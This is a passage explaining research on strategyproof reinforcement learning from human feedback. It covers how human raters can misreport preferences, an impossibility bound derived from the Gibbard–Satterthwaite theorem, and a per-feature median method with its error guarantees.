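If raters who care more get more weight, a rater can gain influence by pretending to care more. Similarly, under the Borda count, a rater can help a favourite by voting against its closest rival in every comparison, even when they prefer the rival to the other option. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for methods under which no rater can gain by misreporting. They assume each rater has sincere preferences and wants the final policy to follow them, rather than being careless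 or malicious.

One strategic rater can provably make an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In one example, the rater disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates the importance of a feature that nobody cares about.

But for some preferences, any strategy-proof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. The proof turns the learning problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, a strategy-proof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule can produce a bad outcome for every other voter, and the second can miss an option that everyone prefers.

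Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that a policy can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. Their method estimates each rater's feature weights separately and takes the median for each feature. Suppose five raters give length weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the fourth rater claims 100 instead of 2, the mean rises from 1 to 20.6 but the median stays at 1. Claiming −100 would move the median to 0, further from the 2 that rater wants.

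Because the true weights are unknown, the method also uses pessimism, choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. A rater can then gain at most on the order of κ√(d/n) by lying, where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ measures how poorly the rater's comparisons cover the possible policies. The guarantee applies to one rater acting alone and does not rule out gains for a coalition.

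If everyone is truthful, the loss in average reward is at most of order

√(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n),

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy alone. The second term comes from estimating each rater's weights. To keep it constant while doubling the number of raters, each rater must make four times as many comparisons.

The first term is the error from using the median instead of the mean. It shrinks as raters are added only if the population's weights have the same median and mean, as they do when tastes are spread symmetrically. In the 80–20 example, the median gap is 2.197, the same as the estimate obtained by treating the minority's labels as flipped. With the Pell Grant information, the median user loses one unit but users gain 1.2 on average, so the method would leave the information out no matter how many students responded.
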